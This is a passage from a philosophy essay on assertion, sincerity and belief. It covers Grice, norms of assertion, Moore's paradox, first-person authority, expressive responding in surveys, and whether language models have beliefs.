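Hearers also learn about beliefs from what speakers leave out. To explain how, H. P. Grice suggested in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that people in conversation normally expect one another to cooperate, which involves following certain *maxims*. Speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner). When a speaker seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for an explanation on which the speaker is still cooperating. What the speaker conveys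 this way, without saying it, is a *conversational implicature*.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann (to give the speakers names) asks Ben where John spends the summer, and Ben answers "Somewhere in Canada." Ann can reason as follows:

1. Ben has given less information than she needs, which seems to break the maxim of quantity.
2. She has no reason to think he is being uncooperative.
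3. So he probably couldn't be more specific without breaking another maxim.
4. The likeliest one is quality, because naming a town would mean saying something he lacked evidence for.
5. So Ben doesn't know where in Canada John goes.

Ben never said that he didn't know. If John had asked Ben to keep the address secret, Ben might have given the same answer, and Ann would have made a mistake at step 2. Ben would have misled her, but he wouldn't have lied, since he asserted something true that he believed.

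The engineer's readers can reason in a similar way. A report would normally say "The bridge is safe", so if she writes "I think the bridge is safe", they may conclude that she wasn't prepared to say so outright. The tourist's companion has no reason to conclude this about him, because she didn't expect a firmer statement.

### How sure must a speaker be?

The engineer's hedge suggests that it takes more confidence to assert something than to believe it. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) defend this view in *Belief is weak*, arguing that believing something only requires thinking it likely, while asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. People readily say "I think it's raining, but I'm not sure", but they sound strange if they say "It's raining, but I'm not sure."

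Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre also take the way people use "not" as a sign that "think" and "believe" stand for a weak attitude. "I don't think it's raining" usually means "I think it isn't raining", a pattern linguists call *neg-raising*, whereas "I'm not certain it's raining" doesn't mean "I'm certain it isn't." Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that English has several other expressions for attributing belief that don't behave this way, so the ordinary concept of belief need not be weak even if the verb "believe" is. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* adds that defenders of the weak view have trouble with beliefs about conditionals, which have the form "if p, then q".

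When Mara says "I believe the bridge is safe", she may mean only that she thinks it more likely than not. But her refusal to say "The bridge is safe" doesn't show that she lacks the belief. Under Kripke's stronger disquotation principle, a frank speaker who is unwilling to assent to a claim doesn't believe it. That conclusion would often be wrong if assent takes as much confidence as assertion.

Timothy Williamson proposed the best-known standard for assertion in 1996: one must assert p only if one knows p. This *knowledge norm* explains why it sounds wrong to tell someone "Your lottery ticket didn't win" before the result is announced, even if there are so many tickets that the speaker is almost certain. She still doesn't know. The norm also explains why hearers challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?" But they ask "Are you sure?" just as readily, and few philosophers think people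 must be certain of what they assert.

Critics think that requiring speakers to know what they assert is too demanding. Suppose you tell a friend that you have a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just taken it. Your statement was false, so you didn't know it, but it still seems proper to have made it. Williamson replies that the assertion breaks the norm but was reasonable to make. Others prefer a weaker norm on which a speaker needs only good reasons for believing what she says.

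Experiments have given conflicting answers about whether an assertion has to be true to be acceptable. John Turri (2013) told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex among her watches, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one. Most said no, which suggests that truth is required. But Maria knew that the inventory was occasionally wrong. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel (2019) removed that detail and asked whether her assertion was permissible, and most participants then accepted it. Markus Kneer (2017) likewise found that people accept false assertions made for good reasons, but not assertions based on a hunch. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann (2021) argued that Turri's participants had interpreted "should" as being about what would serve Maria's aims. The later results favour the view that a speaker needs good reasons for an assertion, even if it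 turns out to be false.

The choice of norm affects what a hearer can infer from a proper assertion. If the knowledge norm is right, a speaker who obeys it believes what she says, because knowing something involves believing it. If she needs only good reasons for what she says, she may not believe it. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of Stella, a teacher and committed creationist who recognises that the evidence favours evolution. She tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Many people think she does what a teacher should, but a pupil who inferred that she believed it would be wrong.

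### Moore's paradox

Stella would sound very odd if she told her class, "*Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but I don't believe it did." G. E. Moore noticed that sentences of this kind are absurd to assert even though they can be true. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" doesn't contradict itself, because it is true of anyone who hasn't noticed the rain. Mara's colleague can say the same thing about her without absurdity ("It's raining, but Mara doesn't believe it is"), and so can Mara the next day ("It was raining, but I didn't believe it was").

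Moore thought that a speaker who says "It is raining, but I don't believe it" contradicts something she implies, because by asserting that it is raining, she implies that she believes it. Because this explanation depends on a link between assertion and belief, philosophers often cite Moore's paradox as evidence that assertions express beliefs.

But it would be just as strange for Mara to think the sentence to herself, where she isn't asserting anything. Another explanation covers this case:

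1. Suppose she believes that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it is.
2. Then she believes that it is raining.
3. So the second half of what she believes is false.

The sentence can be true, and Mara can believe it, but not both at once. If she asserts it sincerely, her own belief makes it false. The argument doesn't work quite so well for "It is raining, but I believe that it isn't." If Mara believes this, she believes that it is raining. She may also believe that it isn't, in which case her beliefs conflict but the sentence can still be true. Asserting it is still absurd because she attributes to herself a belief that she has just rejected.

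Williamson adds "It's raining, but I don't know that it is", which sounds almost as bad. On the knowledge norm, Mara may say this only if she knows both halves. But if she knows the second half, it is true, so she doesn't know the first. She can therefore never properly assert the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we could explain the oddity equally well without a norm, by saying that people represent themselves as knowing what they assert.

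People who hear a sentence of this form usually look for another way to interpret it. Someone who shouts "I've won the lottery, and I don't believe it!" is expressing astonishment. Stella's pupils might conclude that she was giving biologists' view in the first half of her sentence and her own in the second.

### Does asserting express a belief or make a commitment?

Some philosophers explain assertion by the responsibilities the speaker takes on rather than by her state of mind. Robert Brandom argued in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that an assertion commits the speaker to defending her claim against legitimate challenges and entitles her hearers to repeat it and draw conclusions from it. If the driver asks Mara how she knows the bridge is safe, she must give her evidence, refer him to the inspector she relied on, or withdraw the claim. If he tells his wife that the bridge is safe and she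 asks how he knows, he can refer her to Mara.

Other versions stress liability. The philosopher C. S. Peirce held that someone who makes an assertion accepts a penalty if it turns out to be false, unless she has a good excuse. Hedging reduces this liability, so Mara has less to defend if she says "I think the bridge is safe" than if she says "The bridge is safe."

Peter Pagin has objected that a speaker can commit to defending a claim without asserting it. Mara could announce, "I hereby commit myself to defending the claim that the bridge is safe." She would then have to defend the claim if the driver asked her to, but it isn't obvious that she would have told him the bridge is safe.

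If assertion expresses belief, a hearer who trusts Mara's sincerity can conclude that she believes the bridge is safe. If assertion is a commitment, he can conclude, even without trusting her, that she now has to defend the claim or withdraw it, as she would even if she were lying. To infer that she believes the claim, he must also assume that people seldom agree to defend what they think is false, especially when they could be punished for it. This is plausible for an engineer who could lose her licence, but less so for a lawyer or a press officer, whose job is to defend positions they may not share. It is also unclear whether a language model, which nobody can fine or shame, makes assertions in this sense.

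Moore's paradox is easier to explain if assertion expresses belief. Stella can defend the claim that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* as well as any biologist, so a duty to defend what she asserts doesn't explain why she can't add that she doesn't believe it. Some commitment theorists say that a speaker also commits herself not to act in ways that sharply conflict with what she asserts. On that view, if Stella added that she doesn't believe the claim, she would be warning her class that she may not keep this second commitment.

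The two accounts are compatible. Peirce himself thought that someone who asserts something both gives evidence of her belief and accepts liability, and a hearer can use both facts.

### Could a sign guarantee sincerity?

Gottlob Frege introduced an assertion sign into his logical notation to mark the propositions he was putting forward as true. Davidson (1979), in *Moods and Performances*, argued that no sign could guarantee in conversation that a speaker means what they say. If a sign is conventional, everyone who knows the language can use it, so actors, jokers and liars would use it too.

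In "Communication and Convention", Davidson imagined an actor whose part requires him to shout "Fire!" and insist that he means it. Then a real fire breaks out, and he tries to warn the audience with the same words. An assertion sign wouldn't help him, because he would already have used it in the play. Only something the script couldn't have contained, such as smoke coming from the wrong side of the stage, could convince the audience that the danger is real.

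The actor and the liar pose different problems, however. Because the actor isn't asserting anything, his case shows that no sign can guarantee an assertion. The liar's case shows that no sign can guarantee sincerity, even when the speaker is making an assertion. Conventions help somewhat with the first problem, since people who see a stage, a curtain and a printed programme know that the speakers aren't speaking for themselves. No similar convention marks lies, because a lie would fail if listeners recognised it.

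Davidson concluded that no convention connects sentences with sincere assertion, but David Lewis argued in "Languages and Language" (1975) that a population uses a language if its members have a convention of *truthfulness and trust* in it. They are truthful if they say a sentence only when they believe what it means, and trusting if they believe what others say. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people have reason to follow because they expect others to follow it. There must also be an alternative that would have worked as well. Here the alternative is truthfulness in another language, rather than general lying. People in Mara's town could have used "safe" to mean dangerous and understood one another equally well.

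This convention can survive many lies. In *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, Speaks (2008) gives the first condition as speakers *ordinarily* believing what they say, so Davidson's liar is an exception to the regularity but doesn't refute it. She also depends on it, since nobody would believe her lie if people had stopped trusting one another. Schwarz, in *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, argues that Lewis hardly needed to mention trust. If Mara's colleague expects her to say that it is raining only when she believes it is, then her saying so already gives him evidence that she believes it.

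Davidson also doubted that communication requires shared regularities of the kind Lewis described, because hearers cope so well with speakers who depart from them. If a man calls someone "a conniving swine" and clearly means that the person is a schemer, a hearer who thinks "connive" means "pretend not to notice" will understand him anyway. Bennett agrees that making such allowances isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, since the speaker doesn't know that the hearer is making them. But he thinks Lewis's account fits much of ordinary talk, where speaker and hearer expect the same thing of each other.

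Davidson and Lewis can both be right about sincerity, because a statement can be evidence of a belief without guaranteeing it. Suppose the driver initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that Mara believes the bridge is safe. He expects her to say "The bridge is safe" with probability 0.9 if she believes it and 0.3 if she doesn't. After she says it, the probability that she believes it rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If he lowers the 0.3 to 0.1 because she would lose her licence for lying, the probability rises to 0.9. An actor playing Mara would say the line whatever he believed, so the probability that he believes it stays at 0.5. A sign that liars used as freely as honest speakers would also leave the driver's estimate unchanged. These figures assume that Mara, when she is being honest, can tell what she believes.

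## How far can people be trusted about their own beliefs?

An honest speaker can still mislead her hearer if she is wrong about what she believes. People usually assume this is rare. If Mara says "I believe the bridge is safe", her colleague might ask whether she is being honest, but it would be odd for him to accept that she is honest and then ask how she knows she believes it. Philosophers call this presumption that a speaker is right about her own beliefs *first-person authority*.

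### Davidson's case for trust

In "First Person Authority" (1984), Davidson tried to explain where this authority comes from. He thought that saying people look into their own minds doesn't explain it, because that leaves open why they would see better there than in other people's minds. He also rejected Ryle's view that we learn about ourselves as we learn about others, by watching what we say and do. People can usually say what they think without watching themselves.

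His own explanation begins with a single remark. Suppose a woman tells a friend "Wagner died happy."

1. Both of them know that she holds this sentence true.
2. Both of them know that she knows what she meant by it.
3. Anyone who knows that she holds the sentence true, and knows what she meant by it, knows which belief she expressed.
4. So she knows what she believes. Her friend may not, because he still has to work out what she meant.

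To defend the second step, Davidson imagines two people with unrelated languages who are left alone to learn to communicate. The best the speaker can do is use her sounds consistently for things she thinks the hearer can see. Because he is her only hearer, there is no wider usage for her to get wrong. She may fail to make sense, but if he can interpret her at all, her words generally mean what she intends them to mean.

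Davidson accepted that speakers are sometimes wrong about their own attitudes and that other people's evidence can reveal these mistakes. He also assumes that a speaker knows she holds a sentence true, so his argument explains how she knows which belief she expressed, but not how she knows that she has one. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, reports two related objections from Lepore and Ludwig. First, much of what people know about their own minds concerns thoughts they never put into words. Second, even if interpreters have to assume that speakers know what they mean, that doesn't explain why speakers do know it.

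According to *Davidson on Self-Knowledge*, Davidson explains a speaker's knowledge of her own meaning by arguing that nobody could interpret her without presuming that she usually knows what she means. Some readers think he relies instead on the idea that a speaker can always state her meaning by repeating her own sentence without the quotation marks. The paper objects that someone who knows no Spanish can do this too, by saying "I mean Está lloviendo by 'Está lloviendo'".

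### Answering by looking at the world

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans pointed out that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things as you would if they asked whether there will be one. You think about armies and treaties rather than about yourself. Philosophers call this feature of belief *transparency*. It explains how Mara can say what she believes about the bridge by considering the bridge, without observing her own behaviour.

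There is more reason to trust a person about what she thinks now than about what she thought before she was asked. Suppose nobody has asked her whether a footbridge is safe. She thinks it over, decides that it is sound, and says "I believe it's safe." Her statement is true by then, but she may have had no view a minute earlier. Nishi Shah and David Velleman (2005) distinguish asking whether to believe something from asking whether one already believes it. Considering the evidence answers the first question and may change the answer to the second.

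### Does authority conflict with indeterminacy?

Gross argues that a speaker who knows what she means can't always say which of two rival interpretations is right. In his variant of Davidson's example of a woman who calls emeralds "blue", a woman says "That's green" about something her interpreter would call blue. He can't tell whether her word "green" also covers blueish things. She might insist, "By 'green' I mean green, not green or blueish." But he has to interpret this sentence too, and under each interpretation of "green" he can find a reading that makes it true. He can therefore accept that she knows what she means and still have no reason to prefer one interpretation.

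This reply will satisfy only those who agree with Davidson that an ideal interpreter could learn everything about what someone means. Searle would say that the woman knows something the interpreter has missed. But he would then be rejecting Davidson's starting point, so first-person authority doesn't by itself refute indeterminacy.

Lepore and Ludwig also object that a theory on which "gavagai" applies to rabbits and one on which it applies to squirrels can't both be true. Gross notes that this objection doesn't depend on what speakers know about themselves, whether or not Davidson can remove the conflict by assigning each theory to a different language. Gross thinks psycholinguistics and neuroscience may pose a better challenge to Davidson, because they use evidence that neither the speaker nor an ordinary interpreter has.

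### Invented reasons

Davidson thought that people have direct authority about what they believe and want, but less direct authority about which beliefs and desires caused their actions. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, gives strong grounds for doubting what people say about these causes. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the experimenters suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

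Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible reason for it. In other experiments, outsiders who had only read about a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argued that the stocking study shows less than this. The shoppers probably compared the pairs from left to right, and position may have mattered only because it determined which pair they examined last. In that case, a shopper who said she chose a pair because it seemed best could have been right.

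Nisbett and Wilson didn't deny that people know their own current opinions. A shopper can know that she prefers the last pair but be wrong about why. Similarly, Mara's colleague has more reason to trust her when she says she believes the bridge is safe than when she explains why she took the long way round.

### In-between belief

Eric Schwitzgebel (2010) describes a harder case. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she expects less of her black students than of others, and is more surprised when one of them says something clever. If someone asks what she believes, she considers the evidence, as Evans described, and answers that the races are equally intelligent.

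Philosophers disagree about whether she is right about herself:

- She believes it and fails to live up to it. Tamar Gendler (2008) explains such failures by *aliefs*, habitual reactions that can conflict with what a person believes. Her examples include tourists who tremble on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon although they believe it will hold.
- She doesn't believe it, because a belief is whatever guides someone's conduct when she isn't stopping to reflect.
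- She has two conflicting beliefs. Davidson made room for this by suggesting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a mind is weakly partitioned, so that conflicting attitudes need not meet.
- She is in between believing and not believing. This is Schwitzgebel's own verdict.

On Schwitzgebel's dispositionalist view, Juliet has only some of the dispositions that make up the belief. He thinks we should describe which ones she has rather than insist on a yes or no, much as we might say that a man is brave with animals and timid with people. More evidence would not settle the dispute, since the sides could still disagree even if they agreed about everything Juliet would say, do and feel. A representationalist might still look for a stored belief in her head.

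Gendler's explanation works better for the tourists than for Juliet. A tourist can tremble whatever they believe about the strength of the glass. Surprise is more closely tied to belief, because Juliet's surprise at a clever remark shows that she had expected something else.

### What people say and what they do

The sociologist Richard LaPiere (1934) compared people's statements with their conduct. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread in the United States, he travelled around the country with a young Chinese couple. They stopped at 251 hotels, campsites, restaurants and cafés, and only one turned them away. Six months after the visits, he wrote to ask these places whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, nine said it would depend on the circumstances, and one said yes.

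Critics have pointed out that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. The couple were also polite and well dressed, and LaPiere, who was white, was often with them. Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that the two responses could be consistent, because it is easier to refuse strangers by letter than to turn away courteous guests at the desk. A moderately prejudiced owner might do only the first. LaPiere's results show that a general statement can be a poor guide to what someone will do in a particular case, but not that the owners misreported their attitudes.

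### Answers that change

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964) studied more than a thousand Americans who were interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people's answers matched as well after four years as after two. Converse thought this pattern would appear if a minority had firm opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random.

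Christopher Achen (1975) replied that people with steady opinions can give different answers to the same question if it is vague. After allowing for this, he estimated that opinions were far more stable than Converse had supposed. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues (2008) also found much more stability when they averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same issue.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) suggested another explanation: most people have many *considerations* on an issue, some favouring each side, and answer from whichever come to mind. In a 1987 survey, they asked people what they were thinking about as they answered questions on subjects such as government services. Many mentioned reasons on both sides, and those with conflicting reasons gave less stable answers. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) compares Zaller's model to an arcade game in which the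 player lowers a claw into a heap of mixed prizes.

Converse's figure of 13 in 20 is compatible with both accounts, even though the first implies that most people have no opinion and the second that everyone leans towards one side or the other. If 30% of people have firm opinions and the rest toss a coin, the proportion who answer the same way twice is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If instead everyone answers from one consideration picked at random, and 77.4% of each person's considerations favour one side, the proportion is 0.774² + 0.226², which is also about 0.65. A third interview wouldn't distinguish the accounts, because both predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer all three times. After a fourth, the predictions would be 39% and 36%.

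### Answering to show loyalty

People may also know what they think and use a survey to say something else. *How We Do Things with Surveys* applies Austin's theory of speech acts to survey answers. Choosing an option is the locutionary act. What the person does by choosing it, such as reporting a belief or supporting a party, is the illocutionary act, and adding to a published total is a perlocutionary effect. In one example, a woman has an accident while speeding to the polling station and never votes. She may still tell a pollster that she voted, because she takes the question to be about whether she is a good citizen. Political scientists call it *expressive responding* when people give answers that are more favourable to their own side than their actual views are.

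The clearest evidence that people can misstate their own beliefs comes from a survey of nearly 1,400 American adults that Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) ran just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. They showed some respondents a picture of his crowd and a picture of the much larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009, and asked which contained more people. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's, compared with 4% of Democrats. It is hard to believe that so many Republicans misjudged the pictures.

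*Do people lie about their beliefs to express support for their in-group?* points out that Schaffner and Luks had not registered their plan in advance. Ross and Levy, in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years later with a registered plan. They found the same effect, but smaller, according to FORRT's *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) notes that the replication focused mainly on Republicans, so it couldn't test whether Democrats do the same. In the original study, most people in each party chose the right photograph.

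### Hiding the answer

Researchers have several ways to reduce the pressure to give a loyal answer. One is to make answers anonymous, which a *list experiment* does even if the researcher knows who is answering. Half the participants get four statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same four plus the sensitive one. If the first group agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. The researcher can't tell whether a particular person in the second group agrees with it unless she agrees with all five statements or none.

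List experiments have found no sign of expressive responding among American partisans. This may be because these experiments hide people's answers, which removes only the pressure from an audience. *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions* (Graham and Huber, 2022) found that people seem to answer expressively more for their own satisfaction than to be heard. Partisans who enjoy supporting their side can still enjoy it when their answers are hidden.

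Another method is to first ask people the question they would rather answer. A diner who had terrible food may call the service terrible too, unless she can rate the food first. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, used this method to study why people often call political opinions "facts" when they agree with them. Participants did so less often when they could first say whether they agreed, but they became no better overall at telling facts from opinions.

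### Paying for the truth

Researchers can also pay people for accuracy. If the question asks for a probability, they can use a *proper scoring rule*, a payment scheme under which someone expects to earn most by reporting her actual credence. Suppose a researcher asks Ruth, a Republican, how likely unemployment is to rise next year under a Democratic president. If she reports the probability *r*, he will pay her 1 − (1 − *r*)² dollars if it rises and 1 − *r*² dollars if it doesn't. Her credence is 0.3, so her expected payment is:

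0.3 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] + 0.7 × (1 − *r*²)

| Ruth's report | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.70 |
| 0.3 | $0.79 |
| 0.5 | $0.75 |
| 0.8 | $0.54 |

Under the *quadratic* scoring rule, Ruth's expected payment for any credence *p* is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)². She controls only the last term, so her expected payment is highest when *r* equals *p*.

The result assumes that Ruth wants to maximise her expected payment. If she dislikes risk and values money in proportion to its square root, her best report is about 0.35. The result also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not unemployment rises, the same assumption that caused trouble with the taxi rides. Finally, it assumes that she cares about her report only because it affects her payment. Suppose making the Democrats look bad is worth 4 cents to her for every 0.1 she adds to her answer. Her best report is then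 0.5. If the researcher multiplies the payments by ten, her best report falls to 0.32.

John Bullock and colleagues (2015) offered rewards for correct answers to factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree. In a 2008 national survey, the chance of a prize shrank the gap between the parties' answers by about 55%. In a second experiment, with people recruited online, cash payments for correct answers shrank it by about 60%, and by about 80% when "don't know" also earned a smaller sum. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) tested whether people give answers about the economy that flatter their party even when they know, or could work out, that the truth is less flattering.

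These last two possibilities are different. Ruth may know that the economy is doing well and deny it, which is misreporting. Or she may have no ready answer, think of the president's failures, and sincerely conclude that the economy is doing badly. Payment might lead her to remember that her sister found a job easily. The payment would then have changed her belief rather than revealing one she was hiding. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, concludes that partisan gaps often don't reflect sincere, considered disagreement, but that their causes are hard to determine.

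Poliscidata's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* describes a 2026 reanalysis by the political scientist Matthew Graham. Across 44 American studies, the average gap between the parties was 19% of the answer scale, and methods meant to reduce expressive responding cut it to about 14%. Payment for correct answers removed about a third of the gap. Two experiments varied the size of the payment, and neither clearly found that larger sums worked better, though they should if people weigh money against loyalty as Ruth does. There was also no clear sign that strong partisans or educated people answered more expressively than others, although both explanations suggest that they would.

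Recent evidence is mixed on whether partisans believe what they say about the economy. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, a preliminary paper, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans before the 2024 election and 1,017 after Trump's inauguration, about half of whom had also taken part the first time. Some participants received a fixed $4 a year later, and others could earn up to $10 if their inflation forecasts proved accurate. Without the incentive, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.72% to 11.62% when Trump took office, and Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%. The incentive reduced the difference between the parties' forecasts by about 70%. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the disagreement to "cheap talk", but the payments may also have made people think harder. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, however,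 Graham found that the way Democrats and Republicans changed places in their views of the economy after that election may reflect real differences in judgement.

Paying people for correct answers is a poor way to test whether they believe a conspiracy theory, because someone who thinks that officials covered up a fraud will also expect the researcher to have the wrong answer. Graham and Yair (2023) therefore paid people for correctly predicting future events when studying claims that the 2020 presidential election was stolen. They also used a list experiment and asked people to answer honestly, and found very little expressive responding with any of these methods. Fahey (2022) likewise found that encouraging accuracy did not make Republicans less likely to endorse claims of election fraud. Most Republicans who told pollsters that the election was stolen therefore probably believed it.

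## Do language models have beliefs that their statements could reveal?

Pollsters who pay respondents for accuracy or keep their answers secret assume that each respondent has a view, or will form one, that the answer could misstate. This assumption is in doubt for language models. Suppose a driver types "Is North Bridge safe?" into a chatbot and it outputs "North Bridge is safe." The driver needs some reason to think the chatbot has beliefs at all before asking whether it believes this. What would count as a reason depends on what a belief is.

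### A model that invents a name

For an interpretationist, the chatbot has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say roughly that a good explanation must be simpler than its rivals and still predict accurately what the system would do in many other situations. Explaining an apple's fall by a desire to reach the ground fails this test, because gravity is just as simple and predicts more. But a desire for coffee is a good explanation of why a person buys one, since an explanation in terms of her cells would be far more complicated.

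The rival explanation is that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call this view *bibliotechnism*, and they think it can explain a lot. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy comes from words a biographer wrote about him. They call this *derivative* meaning. Even a sentence nobody has written before can have it, if the model takes its words from human text and combines them in a way that depends on that text being intelligible.

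Names that a model invents are harder for the bibliotechnist to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state facts about them under the invented name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. A simple explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre.

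A bibliotechnist could trace the reference to the intentions of the people who built the model, rated its answers, wrote the prompt or read the result. Lederman and Mahowald find the appeal to readers the most promising, but a reader can also make sense of letters that the wind has blown into sand, even though those letters mean nothing.

It is less clear that the model had Robespierre in mind. Much of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died with him. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues described a similar problem in 2023, using the game of twenty questions. A chatbot may output that it has thought of an object and then answer questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Someone who had chosen an object would name the same one each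 time. An interpretationist should therefore regenerate the end of the conversation and check whether "Marion Starlight" keeps the same identity.

How much such a case should change a reader's mind depends on her credence in interpretationism. Suppose that credence is 0.4, and she thinks the probability that models have beliefs is 0.5 if interpretationism is true and 0.1 if it is false. Her overall credence is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the invented name raises the first probability to 0.8, her overall credence rises to 0.38. In the published version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald say only that interpretationists *may* hold that models have beliefs. They add that, on this view, very simple creatures could have beliefs and belief doesn't require consciousness.

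The driver also needs to know which beliefs would explain the reply about the bridge. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that if people produced outputs like a chatbot's, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative responses and believed their words did so. But believing that "North Bridge is safe" would be a cooperative reply is different from believing that the bridge is safe. The chatbot might have both beliefs or only the first, and its reply is consistent with either possibility.

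### Belief with an asterisk

Dispositionalists would decide whether a chatbot believes what it says by looking at what else it tends to do. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, argues that whether something believes a claim depends only on fairly superficial facts about how it would behave, what it would consciously experience and what it would go on to infer or intend. Its internal wiring matters only because it supports these dispositions. He defends this by asking why we care what people believe. When we ask whether a friend thinks plaid dungarees are hideous, we want to know what she would wear, say and feel, and a discovery about her neurons would not change the answer.

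Because Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience among the relevant facts, he thinks a system without any could be at best a borderline believer. To avoid settling whether models are conscious, he introduces *belief\**, which requires only the behaviour and whatever inner transitions can be defined in terms of it. A chatbot believes\* that North Bridge is safe if:

- it consistently outputs this, in some form of words, when someone asks
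- it often outputs this when it is relevant to another question, such as which route to take
- it rarely outputs the opposite, or text that would suggest ignorance if a person had written it
- it tends to draw obvious conclusions from this and its other beliefs\*
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence comes in

When Schwitzgebel tried two models in early 2025, they often fell short. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. Asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered "iron", then worked out that the atomic number must be 27 and correctly ended with cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought models did much better on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models may do better on the periodic table too, but one reply still wouldn't be enough to show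 the driver that a model has a belief\*. He could ask again in a new conversation, or ask for a route for a heavy lorry and see whether the route crosses the bridge.

Schwitzgebel doesn't think there is a sharp line between having a belief\* and lacking one, and he suggests attributing one whenever that is good enough for the purpose at hand. He also expects people to drop the asterisk. If a nursing robot left pills in a drawer yesterday, someone has since moved them, and the robot goes back to the drawer to get them, it is natural to say that the robot thinks the pills are still there.

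### Representing the world

On a representationalist view, the driver's question is about what goes on inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether a model's *activations*, the temporary patterns of numbers in the network as it processes a text, represent things in the world. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them:

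- *Information.* The activations carry information about the world. Researchers who trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello could work out from its activations which pieces were on the board.
- *Causal effect.* The model's outputs depend on these activations.
- *Reasoning.* The model uses its representations in ways that resemble ordinary human reasoning.
- *Structure.* Relations among the internal states mirror relations among the things they represent, such as colours and directions.
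- *Selection.* Some process favoured these states because of what they do. In toads, natural selection favoured perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, which are often flies. In a model, training favours settings that reduce errors of prediction.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favourable results, including evidence that the Othello model may choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. They accept that a system such as a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of the conditions to a degree, but they think language models meet them much more fully.

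Even if they are right, a representation of the bridge isn't yet a belief about it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four further requirements for an internal state to count as a belief. The state should generally be true where we would expect the system to be right, fit with the system's other states of the same kind, occur across different subjects, and help produce the system's behaviour. A state that affected answers to quiz questions about bridges, but never the choice of a route, would fail the last requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

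Even if the chatbot has a suitable inner state, its output may not match that state. The output would then be only evidence of the state, and the driver would face the same problem that Mara's colleague faced with a possible liar.

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever don't start from a theory of belief, but argue that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. A person usually needs to know something to answer a question, and to know it she must believe it. But a sceptic can deny that a chatbot answers questions in the sense that requires knowledge. A departure board shows passengers which platform they need, and nobody thinks it has beliefs about trains. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a departure board can't explain its answer or handle an unexpected follow-up. This makes the chatbot a better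 candidate for having beliefs, but it again raises the question of which abilities are enough.

### Prediction, lookup tables and Turing's test

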